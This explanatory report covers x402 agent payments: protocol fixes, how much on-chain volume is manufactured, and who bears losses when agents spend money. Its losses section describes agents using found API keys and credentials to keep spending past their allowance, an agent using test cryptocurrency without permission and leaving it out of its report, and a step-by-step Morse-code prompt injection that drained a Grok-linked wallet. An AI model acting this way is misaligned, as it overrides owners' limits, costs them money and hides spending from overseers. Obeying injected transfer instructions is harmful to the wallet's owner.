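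A day after that change, the project issued a security notice, GitLab's *GHSA-qr2g-p6q7-w82m* (2026), about a flaw that affected sellers paid on Solana through facilitators with outdated software. The notice gives no technical details, but its timing fits the duplicate-payment fix. Endor Labs, a software security company, lists the corrected versions as 2.6.0 of the JavaScript package for Solana, 2.3.0 for Python and 2.5.0 for Go. Buyers don't need to upgrade, nor do sellers unless they run their own facilitator.

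Wang and colleagues reported their findings to 14 of the 15 facilitators in January 2026. By 6 February, Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami had confirmed six vulnerabilities and fixed some of them.

Coinbase has also paid for outside reviews of its settlement contracts. In one, the security company Cantina confirmed that Coinbase had removed a field that buyers could fill with large amounts of data to raise a facilitator's costs. Cantina also found a low-risk problem in which the contracts accepted payments of zero, which use up the one-time number without moving money. Cantina's second review, *Coinbase*, covers batch settlement and lists 12 findings. Coinbase fixed nine, including the most serious, and acknowledged the other three.

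None of these repairs adds the requested item to an x402 signature. Adding it would change what wallets sign, and wallets, sellers and facilitators would all have to adopt the change.

### Why the tests don't give a failure rate

Ling and colleagues found that 99.6 percent of the sellers in Coinbase's catalogue offered only "exact" payments, which don't specify the item being bought. This leaves those sellers' transactions exposed to one item being swapped for another, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done so. Wang and colleagues' count of vulnerabilities includes 12 facilitators through which buyers might get free service, but the researchers fully demonstrated this for only two and judged the other ten to be at high risk.

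If a server delivers a service 248 times for one payment, the blockchain records only the payment, so blockchain records can't reveal the extra deliveries. Failed settlements are easier to see. Wang and colleagues found that 1.99 percent of x402 transactions on Base failed between October and December 2025, compared with 0.018 percent on Solana. More than half of the failures on Base involved an already used or cancelled authorisation, and these came from only 57 sending addresses. Attackers reusing payments could produce this pattern, but so could faulty software that keeps retrying.

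Ling and colleagues report a failure rate of about 0.02 percent in the settlement records they examined, roughly a hundredth of Wang and colleagues' figure for Base. So even the rate of visible failures depends heavily on which payments researchers include. A seller could count free deliveries only by comparing its server logs with the payments it received.

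## Measurements of real payments

Estimates of how much agents buy this way also depend on which payments researchers include. In *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), the blockchain-data company Bitquery put the August total at $2.59 billion on five blockchains. Jin and colleagues, who collected their data on 3 August, found $639,049 over 30 days on Base.

### What counts as an x402 payment

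Most of that gap comes from the definition. The agent's request, the quote and the delivery happen on the web, and the blockchain records only a signed transfer of USDC. Shops, trading venues and bridges (services that move money from one blockchain to another) use the same kind of transfer. Bitquery counted all of these transfers, and a single bridge accounted for 88 percent of the money.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower rule, counting a USDC transfer on Base only if it used a signed authorisation and was submitted by one of 30 known x402 facilitators. It found 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. Without the facilitator requirement, the total would have been $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that ever submitted such a payment would have given $42.3 billion, because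 those addresses also handle a lot of unrelated money.

The rule can also miss genuine purchases, since a seller that settles its own payments doesn't need a facilitator.

### Sorting the payments

To estimate how much of the $44.1 million was independent spending, the researchers traced where payers got their money and where sellers sent it. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds, or whose addresses had the same specially chosen ending. They then sorted each payment by who was paying whom:

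| Category | Who pays whom | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | both wallets are in one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | the payment reaches someone outside any group the payer belongs to | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

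Almost all the self-payments came from three wallets in November 2025. They paid themselves 27.1 million times, then all stopped within the same two seconds.

The largest internal group was connected to a service called lnpay. A funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's receiving address. Of the $415,765 that arrived there, $408,848 went back to the funder. The other $6,917 left the group, so the researchers classed the 31.6 million payments as internal, not fictitious.

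An internal payment isn't necessarily fake. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents might fund them all from one account, which would look similar on the blockchain. Ling, Zhou and colleagues make no claim about intent, but they argue that such payments still don't count as independent purchases, just as entries in a payment processor's own ledger don't count as sales. If the largest group were genuine, fictitious and internal payments would still make up 61.9 percent of payments, down from 85 percent.

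### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

Only the fictitious payments are certainly not purchases, so the most that independent buyers could have spent is the value of the other two categories:

$7,423,344 + $12,835,402 = $20,258,746.

The researchers' lower figure, $187,861, is the unattributed money they could trace to sellers listed in Coinbase's catalogue. The remaining $12.6 million of unattributed money went to addresses outside the catalogue, which might belong to private data services or be ordinary wallets. Independent spending therefore averaged between $671 and $72,353 a day over the 280 days.

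The lower figure may still be too high, because a payer and a catalogue seller could belong to the same person even if the researchers found no link between them. The upper figure can include purchases unrelated to an agent's work, such as payments to create new crypto tokens.

The researchers also trained software on examples labelled by people, then used it to classify the 457,400 payers in the unattributed category. It flagged 88 percent of them as behaving like manufactured traffic. But the researchers warn that the labels may reflect stereotypes, because genuine agents also make small, regular payments at all hours.

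### Why payment counts are cheap to inflate

Someone can make x402 payments between their own wallets millions of times at almost no cost, because they keep the money and the facilitator usually pays the network fee. Ling, Zhou and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583, or 0.26 cents each. A second estimate, from a larger sample of fees, was $142,996.

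Some people also have an incentive to inflate the payment count. Public sites rank x402 services by number of payments, and some crypto tokens are easier to promote when activity looks high. When the largest facilitator began charging per payment on 1 January 2026, the daily count fell by about 684,000. Some large groups of wallets shut down within days of the change, so the fee may not explain the whole drop.

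Between October and December 2025, payments grew even though the number of active payers fell from 175,234 to 46,791, because the average number of payments per payer rose from 23 to 920.

The pattern continued into the summer. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days, or about three times a second. On the Polygon blockchain, a few hundred wallets made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. These two groups of payments made up 83 percent of what Bitquery classed as agent payments, leaving about 2.2 million other payments a month.

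That makes record highs in the number of payments hard to interpret. Cryptopolitan (2026) reported 8.7 million x402 transfers in the week of 17 August, the highest weekly total that year and up from under a million in March. At three payments a second, the wallet on Base alone would make about 1.8 million a week.

### Many listings, few working sellers

The number of services on offer is inflated too. Ling, Zhou and colleagues compared Coinbase's catalogue from June 2026 with the payment records:

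| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings that accept payment on Base | 25,163 |
| Separate addresses that would receive the money | 811 |
| Addresses that had ever received a payment | 624 |
| Addresses that had earned at least $10 in total | 249 |

Two addresses accounted for 77 percent of the listings but had earned about $2,234 between them. Among the 624 that had received any payment, the median total was $3.96.

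The researchers also sent one unpaid request to each of the 910 web hosts behind these listings. 805 hosts responded, but only 474 returned a payment request, as a working x402 service should. The researchers deliberately kept the test minimal, trying one type of request at one address per host, so it may have missed services that expect a different request.

Variable pricing was even rarer. Only 259 listings offered the "upto" scheme, in which the buyer authorises a maximum charge, and 185 of those came from one address that had never received a payment. All 11 addresses offering "upto" had earned at most $1,041, including any fixed-price sales.

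More recent figures from Bitquery show that a small group of sellers continued to receive payments. The median seller on Base earned $2.50 in August, when fewer than 6 percent of July's 80,642 sellers received anything. But about three quarters of the roughly 1,300 sellers with at least ten payments in July were still receiving money in August, as were 97 percent of the 95 sellers with at least a thousand.

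### How TRM Labs and Chainalysis measured it

TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, tried to separate agents from other software. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, describes how it started with 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. It then removed:

- addresses that paid themselves;
- bulk payments from only one or two payers;
- sellers with fewer than ten different buyers.

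This left $25.62 million, or about half. Ling, Zhou and colleagues also excluded roughly half the value, but the two studies removed different payments. As Hodge describes the filters, a group like lnpay's could pass the last two because its receiving address had 337 payers. Tracing where the money came from detects such a group more reliably than counting buyers.

TRM next looked for payers that might be agents. Its looser test required payments that averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter test also required the activity to continue over several months, and the payer either to have a record in ERC-8004, the public agent registry, or to have paid more than one seller. The tests put agents' share of the remaining money at between 0.6 and 7.5 percent:

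0.006 × $25.62 million = about $154,000

0.075 × $25.62 million = about $1.92 million.

The lower figure is close to Ling, Zhou and colleagues' $187,861, but the two don't confirm each other because TRM's depends on how the payer behaved and the other on where the money went. TRM's assumption that agents pay varied prices is questionable. The analyst's agent buys searches, filings and market data at different prices, so it would count as an agent, but one that only buys one-cent searches would look like a simple script. Hodge acknowledges that this may lead TRM to undercount agents.

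Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis company, gives a more optimistic account in *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*, published on 14 October. It counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base by the end of September, according to *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026). *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that there had been only about 1,500 in mid-2025.

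Chainalysis appears to use a narrower definition of a payment than Ling, Zhou and colleagues. Its total is close to their 136.7 million but covers three more months. Adding the 11.64 million payments that Jin and colleagues counted over the summer would bring Ling, Zhou and colleagues' total to more than 148 million by early August.

Chainalysis also found that the median time between an agent wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About 90 percent of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71 percent a year earlier. Grigera Naón writes that this suggests developers are paying for continuing work, not just experiments.

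That is plausible, but a script that creates a group of wallets and starts them immediately would also spend quickly and need more money. In Ling, Zhou and colleagues' data, payers in the fictitious category lasted longest, with a median of 220 days between first and last payment, compared with 16 days for customers of catalogue services. Steady activity is therefore weak evidence of real customers, including for the busy sellers that Bitquery found.

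Other totals vary just as widely. The blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a report by the crypto trading firm Keyrock that put agents' payments at $73 million. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on research with the data company Artemis, gives $15.0 million for x402 over almost the same period, after removing payments identified as tests or as made to inflate activity.

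| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyrock, cited by OpenZeppelin | agent payments on blockchains, May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | $0.41 |
| Visa and Artemis | x402, May 2025 to 21 April 2026, adjusted | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | $0.14 |
| Ling, Zhou and colleagues | x402 on Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.32 |
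| TRM Labs (Hodge) | x402 on three blockchains since May 2025, before filtering | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.26 |
| Jin and colleagues | x402 on Base, 30 days in summer 2026 | 11.64 million | $639,049 | $0.05 |

### What buyers pay for, and how much

Running AI models is the largest category of purchase in Chainalysis's report, followed by data and search, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* [After 138 million on-chain payments, what are AI agents actually buying?] (2026). Wallets in the United States accounted for 88.1 percent of the payments for running models. Grigera Naón writes that agents also pay for tools that check code for security flaws.

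Hodge found that the mix changed sharply over time. In late 2025, most of the money that TRM could match to a type of seller went to speculation, much of it apparently the creation of joke cryptocurrencies. A single AI analysis service also received a burst of payments. In the first half of 2026, one payment contract dominated. AI services returned in mid-2026, through an intermediary that passes on agents' payments.

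Users had to pay through x402 to create PING tokens, and crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* attributes a large portion of the protocol's early activity to PING. The payments were real, but users weren't buying services for an agent's work.

Most payments are for a few cents or less. More than 87 percent of those in Chainalysis's report were under 10 cents. In Keyrock's data, 76 percent were below 30 cents and most were between 1 and 10 cents, according to LeoDex's *AI agents settle $73M on crypto rails, Keyrock report shows*. The prices of the searches, filings and market data in the analyst's example fall within that range. Dune, a blockchain-data company, sells its data to agents for $0.05 per credit.

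Typical payments can still be a poor guide to market prices when so much of the money is circulating. On Polygon, the median payment in August was exactly one cent, but about 70 percent of payments belonged to the one-cent loop that Bitquery found. Averages are misleadingly high because a few large transfers raise them. Visa states that the average payment on both x402 and MPP is a fraction of a cent, but its own totals imply averages of about 14 cents for x402 and 22 cents for MPP.

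### Payments that blockchains don't show

Public records also leave out some of the real spending. A thousand calls in an MPP session may appear on the blockchain as two transactions, compared with a thousand under x402's "exact" scheme. Comparing payment counts would therefore make MPP look much less popular than x402 even if agents bought the same amount through each.

Little is known about MPP's use so far. Visa reports about 115,000 transactions worth a total of roughly $25,000 in the first few weeks after MPP's launch in March 2026, when its directory already listed more than 100 services, according to Dune. These figures are too early to show lasting demand.

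Card payments through MPP are harder to count because they don't settle on a blockchain. According to its documentation, Dune's data on agent payments covers MPP only on Tempo's blockchain. Prepaid accounts are missing too, because only the seller and its customer have records of the individual calls. Card networks and sellers could publish totals for this kind of spending, but they would need some way to tell agents from other software.

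### What a payment record can't establish

Payment records don't show whether an agent decided to buy something or whether the seller delivered it. A model that compares two filings and buys the cheaper one leaves the same record as a script that buys a filing every hour. Even a perfect count of independent purchases wouldn't show how often agents spend money well.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues measured how much each payer's activity varied over the day, on a scale where zero means no variation. The median was 0.79 for customers of catalogue services and 0.08 for fictitious payers. The customers' daily rhythm suggests that people start much of the work, as the analyst does when asking for a report. The rhythm doesn't show whether a person or a model chose each purchase, and an agent that works through the night would look more like the fictitious payers on this measure.

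There is less evidence that sellers deliver what buyers pay for. One checkout system on Base holds the buyer's money before releasing it to the seller, and Bitquery found that it completed 168,413 of 168,506 payments in August and refunded 70. The release of the money doesn't prove that anything arrived, although Bitquery takes these figures as a sign that buyers were satisfied. The payments were also much larger on average than the price of a paid call, at about $35 each for the main processor. An agent that buys a faulty filing for two cents may never notice the fault or ask for a refund.

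### Early infrastructure or manufactured activity?

Companies in the field see the beginnings of a real market. Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, told Grigera Naón that growth was likely to be exponential as more platforms accept agents' payments. Visa describes x402 as evidence of sustained demand from machines, even after adjusting for artificial activity. Both companies have a commercial interest in digital payments, but their argument could hold even if most of today's payments aren't genuine. The software handles millions of tiny payments, and a useful system can begin with a lot of testing and speculation.

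Cumulative payments alone can't show that demand is growing, because the total never falls. Better evidence would be a rising number of unrelated buyers who spend their own money with several sellers and continue when they have to pay the network fees. Ling, Zhou and colleagues found that, among the 40 largest sellers on Base, a typical pair had no customers in common. Sellers should share more customers if agents choose between them, as the analyst's does, but not if each customer uses only one specialised service.

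Sceptics have strong evidence that most payments on Base, by number, were manufactured, since 85 percent of them were fictitious or internal. Their evidence that hardly anyone buys anything is weaker. To establish that, they would need to show that the internal groups aren't companies paying on behalf of real customers, and to identify who received the $12.6 million that went to addresses outside the catalogue.

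Records from the sellers could help settle both questions. Ling, Zhou and colleagues suggest looking outside the blockchain for confirmation that a seller delivered something. For example, if lnpay could match its 31.6 million payments to requests from unrelated customers, that would show that much of the largest internal group is real business.

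## Reported losses and who bears them

Blockchain records can't show whether a payment harmed the agent's owner, but some owners have publicly described their losses. Few of these accounts are well supported. The ones below concern either transfers of cryptocurrency tokens or usage bills, where a provider meters a customer's use and charges for it afterwards. None involves an agent buying separate paid calls from sellers, as the analyst's agent does, but they show how an agent with access to money can spend more than its owner intended.

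### Runaway usage bills

The most detailed account is a developer's post on OpenAI's community forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*. In July 2026, the developer divided a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, under a ChatGPT subscription. When one session used up its allowance, it kept working by writing programs that called OpenAI's pay-as-you-go API, using a key from a settings file in its working folder. In one day the programs made 1,917 requests, which cost about $453, or about 24 cents each. They also ran up charges on Google's Gemini API that the developer couldn't separate from those for ordinary use.

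The developer had told the agent not to use ChatGPT's website but hadn't mentioned the paid API. The account had a $600 monthly spending limit, with alerts at 80 and 100 percent, yet the July bill came to $812.47. Separate programs made the calls, so none appeared in Codex's request log, and the developer found the charges on the billing page. OpenAI's support team closed the first claim without compensation, citing its terms of use, and Google also refused to compensate the developer.

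Forbidding the spending in the prompt might not have helped. Improvado, a marketing-data company, describes a night when its agents ran up a bill even though staff had told them not to. When the agents met an obstacle, they found a working credential on the machine and carried on. No alert went off.

An agent can also buy far more than a task needs. In May 2026, someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network. Lan Tian (2026) published the network members' conversations about the agent in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent rented five large servers and other equipment, then created duplicates by repeatedly running its set-up instructions, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged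 the card $6,531.30. The community estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. A budget alert might have come too late, because AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours.

An agent stuck in a loop can run up charges even faster. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from a report by Mandiant, Google's security business. A financial company's agent was checking its accounting ledger when a corrupted value made one of its tools fail. The agent kept trying to repair the record, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour that cost about $50,000. There was no attacker, and nothing limited the number of attempts.

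BestHub's *Burned $1400 in an Hour* describes a smaller loop in the coding tool Cursor, which had a monthly spending limit but no cap per day or per task. *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a job that went 860 percent over budget and failed. The budget was therefore about $190,000, and it evidently didn't work as a hard limit.

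### Stolen keys

Someone who steals a key can spend the owner's money without deceiving an agent. InfoQ describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers copied access keys from one of its servers and ran Claude models on its account, and the agency was charged $14,000 in a single day. It had been experimenting with a chatbot that it expected to cost less than $100, but the keys gave access to every available model.

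Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen model credentials, and Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 a day in some cases. These losses result from theft rather than an agent's judgement, but a thief with the key to an agent's wallet could also get around any limit in the agent's own code.

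### Token transfers

In February 2026, a developer known as Pash gave a bot called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to turn the money into $1 million. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, strangers then created a token named after the bot, and the bot ended up with 5 percent of the supply. A user on X asked it for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency) for a relative's tetanus treatment. The bot sent all of its holding in the token, worth about $250,000, and later wrote that it had meant to send $4.

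The transfer had no size limit. The tokens were a gift, and selling 5 percent of a new token's supply would probably lower its price, so $250,000 overstates the loss. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) cites the case to warn that users are responsible for their trading agents' mistakes.

In May 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to take tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The trading service Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describe roughly the same steps:

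1. The attacker sent the wallet a Bankr membership token, which apparently expanded the transfers it could make.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it for Bankr's bot.
3. The decoded text was an instruction to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens, and Bankr's bot carried it out.

The database lists the value taken from the Grok wallet as about $200,000, while ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* gives $175,000. Although the attacker never had the wallet's key, the wallet's limits failed because a stranger could loosen them by sending a gift.

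An agent may also fail to report what it spent. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, reports that one of OpenAI's research agents used test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. An analyst who checked only the agent's report would miss such a payment, though it would still appear in the wallet's history.

### What the cases can establish

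Other reports are less reliable. DeFi Rate's *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep* describes two agents that spent 11 days asking each other for clarification, which cost more than $47,000. Carpenter (2026), in *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days*, gives the same cost and duration but describes four agents stuck retrying. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that a single prompt to Codex led to 826 further tasks. The $78,000 is an estimate, and most of the logs that could confirm it are gone.

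A well-documented case shows that a failure can happen and often how it happened. Such cases can't be used to estimate how common failures are, because hardly anyone publishes an account of an agent that spent money as intended, and large or strange losses attract more attention than a duplicate two-cent payment.

The better-documented cases also differ in how much money came back:

| Case | Kind of loss | Amount | Missing or failed limit | Money returned |
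|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex analysis job | usage bill | about $453 | monthly limit didn't stop spending | none |
| DN42 scan | usage bill | $6,531.30 | no cap on servers or spending | AWS cut the bill to $1,894 |
| Cursor loop | usage bill | $1,400 | no cap per day or task | all |
| Accounting agent | usage bill | about $50,000 | no limit on attempts | unknown |
| Three-person agency | usage bill, stolen keys | $14,000 | keys gave access to all models | unknown |
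| Lobstar Wilde | token transfer, wrong amount | about $250,000 | no cap per transfer | unknown |
| Grok-linked wallet | token transfer, prompt injection | $175,000 to $200,000 | a stranger could expand permissions | about 80% |

Refunds depended largely on the goodwill of whoever had the money. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, confirmed a full refund after the user complained publicly. The Codex user received no refund despite having invoices and usage records. In the Grok case, most of the money was returned after people identified and contacted the attacker.

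### Whether a purchase binds the owner

In the United States, a purchase would usually bind the analyst even if software had made it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, covers contracts made by "electronic agents", which are programs that act for someone without a person reviewing each action. Under the act, two of these programs can form a binding contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

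In their official comments, the drafters call such a program a tool and say its user is generally responsible for the results. They had in mind software that follows preset rules, but they foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A court might therefore treat a language-model agent differently, but an owner can't count on that.

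The Act lets people undo some of their own mistakes. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 when ordering from a seller's software can cancel if the software offered no chance to correct the error. They must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything they received, and not have benefited from it. This right doesn't cover an owner whose software buys the wrong filing.

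The contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply to that purchase. An owner has a better case if the seller knew of the error, for example because the seller had asked the agent to pay again for a filing it had already delivered. The owner would still have to identify the seller and prove what it knew, which is rarely worth the effort for a two-cent purchase.

### Why a payment within the limit may count as authorised

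A binding contract settles what the owner owes the seller. Whether a bank has to refund the payment is a separate question. For US consumers' bank accounts, the main rules are in Regulation E, under which an unauthorised transfer is one that

- someone other than the consumer initiated,
- without actual authority to do so, and
- from which the consumer received no benefit.

Suppose the analyst gives an agent $0.50 to spend, and it buys the same two-cent filing twice. The second payment was a mistake, but it looks authorised because the analyst allowed payments of that size. The analyst could argue that the permission covered only purchases useful for the report, but the bank can't see the instructions in the prompt, only that the payment was within the limit.

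The owner may bear the loss even when an agent spends more than its limit. Under Regulation E, a transfer is not unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it a card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official interpretation holds the consumer fully liable even if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the permission they were given. The rule was written for people, so it is unclear whether software counts as "a person".

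Prompt injection makes it harder to decide who bears a loss. If a thief steals a bank card, the consumer is normally liable for at most $50 if they report it within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if they report it later. Liability can be higher if the consumer doesn't report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of receiving a statement that lists them. When a web page tricks an agent into paying, however, the consumer gave the agent access voluntarily and the attacker never had it. The consumer could argue that the attacker really initiated the transfer, while the bank could argue that the agent had permission to make it.

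*Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as "murky". Banks may soon have to resolve disputes over losses. *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (Bonk, 2026) cites sources at several banks who say that agents have acted independently of users' instructions.

Regulation E also covers only accounts used mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If the analyst's employer owns the account, the employer has to rely on its contracts with the bank, card company or wallet provider. It is also unclear whether the regulation covers stablecoin wallets. In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed an interpretation that would have applied it to some digital-currency accounts, but withdrew the proposal that May.

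### Consent in the European Union

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the payment provider. An owner could therefore approve a series of purchases in advance. Strong customer authentication is harder for an agent to satisfy. It requires proof of the payer's identity from at least two of three categories: something the payer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, this check must also be tied to a specific amount and payee.

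An agent can't supply its owner's fingerprint, but small payments can be exempt from authentication. Providers may skip it for online payments of up to €30 until the payments since the last check exceed a limit, which is either €100 in total or five payments, depending on the provider. A provider that counts payments would interrupt the analyst's agent before its ninth purchase, while one that adds up the amounts would not.

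EU rules also favour payers more in some disputes. The provider must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects fraud by the payer. A record that someone used the card or account doesn't necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment. Payers can also claim back certain authorised payments, such as card charges, if they didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. That could help when an agent approves a payment before knowing the final price. But businesses can agree to give up several of these rights, so the analyst's employer may not have them.

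Whether the rules protect a stablecoin payment depends partly on who controls the wallet. In June 2025, the European Banking Authority advised national regulators to treat some stablecoin wallets that companies hold for customers as payment accounts. An owner who holds the wallet's only key may have no payment provider to claim a refund from.

### Card disputes and stablecoin transfers

When a cardholder disputes a charge, a third party such as the bank that issued the card can reverse it, even if the seller objects. In the US, credit-card holders are generally liable for no more than $50 of unauthorised use. Consumers can also dispute a charge when the seller didn't deliver as agreed, usually within 60 days of the statement. Businesses depend more on the card networks' own dispute rules.

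A settled stablecoin transfer has no equivalent process, and the sender can't reverse it. Circle can freeze USDC at a particular address, which may help in a theft investigation, but it doesn't normally judge the quality of a filing. The analyst would have to ask the seller for a refund.

Control of the wallet doesn't always determine who should compensate the owner. According to CryptoSlate, Bankr's developer said that the Grok-linked wallet belonged to whoever controlled the X account, and that neither Bankr nor xAI staff controlled it. But Bankr's software had accepted the instruction to transfer the tokens.

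Better records would make disputes easier to resolve under either system. An article in Fortune (2026) proposes giving each task a short-lived reference number, linked to the owner's signed instructions, that every company involved would keep. If the analyst disputed a filing, the wallet provider and the seller could use the number to find their records of the same job. Insurance could cover some of the remaining losses. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a proposal to insure against agents' financial errors.

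### One cent, 10,000 times

Most errors in paid calls are too small to justify any of these remedies. At $30 an hour, a complaint that takes the analyst ten minutes to write costs $5, which is 500 times what a refund of a one-cent overcharge would recover.

Repetition changes the calculation. The same error made 10,000 times costs

10,000 × $0.01 = $100,

and if one seller is responsible, a single $5 complaint could recover all of it. If the errors are spread evenly over 100 sellers, each owes only $1, and no single complaint is worth making.

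Small errors can also take a long time to become worth disputing. A company that produces 200 reports a day, with nine purchases each, makes 1,800 purchases a day. If sellers overcharge by one cent on one purchase in 20, the company loses $0.90 a day and takes about 111 days to reach 10,000 errors, or $100. If it had 60 days from each monthly statement to dispute a charge, it could no longer dispute the earliest ones by then.

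A seller could also collect the same $100 by taking one cent from each of 10,000 owners, none of whom would lose enough to justify a complaint. A wallet provider or facilitator that handles payments for many of those owners would be more likely to notice the pattern.
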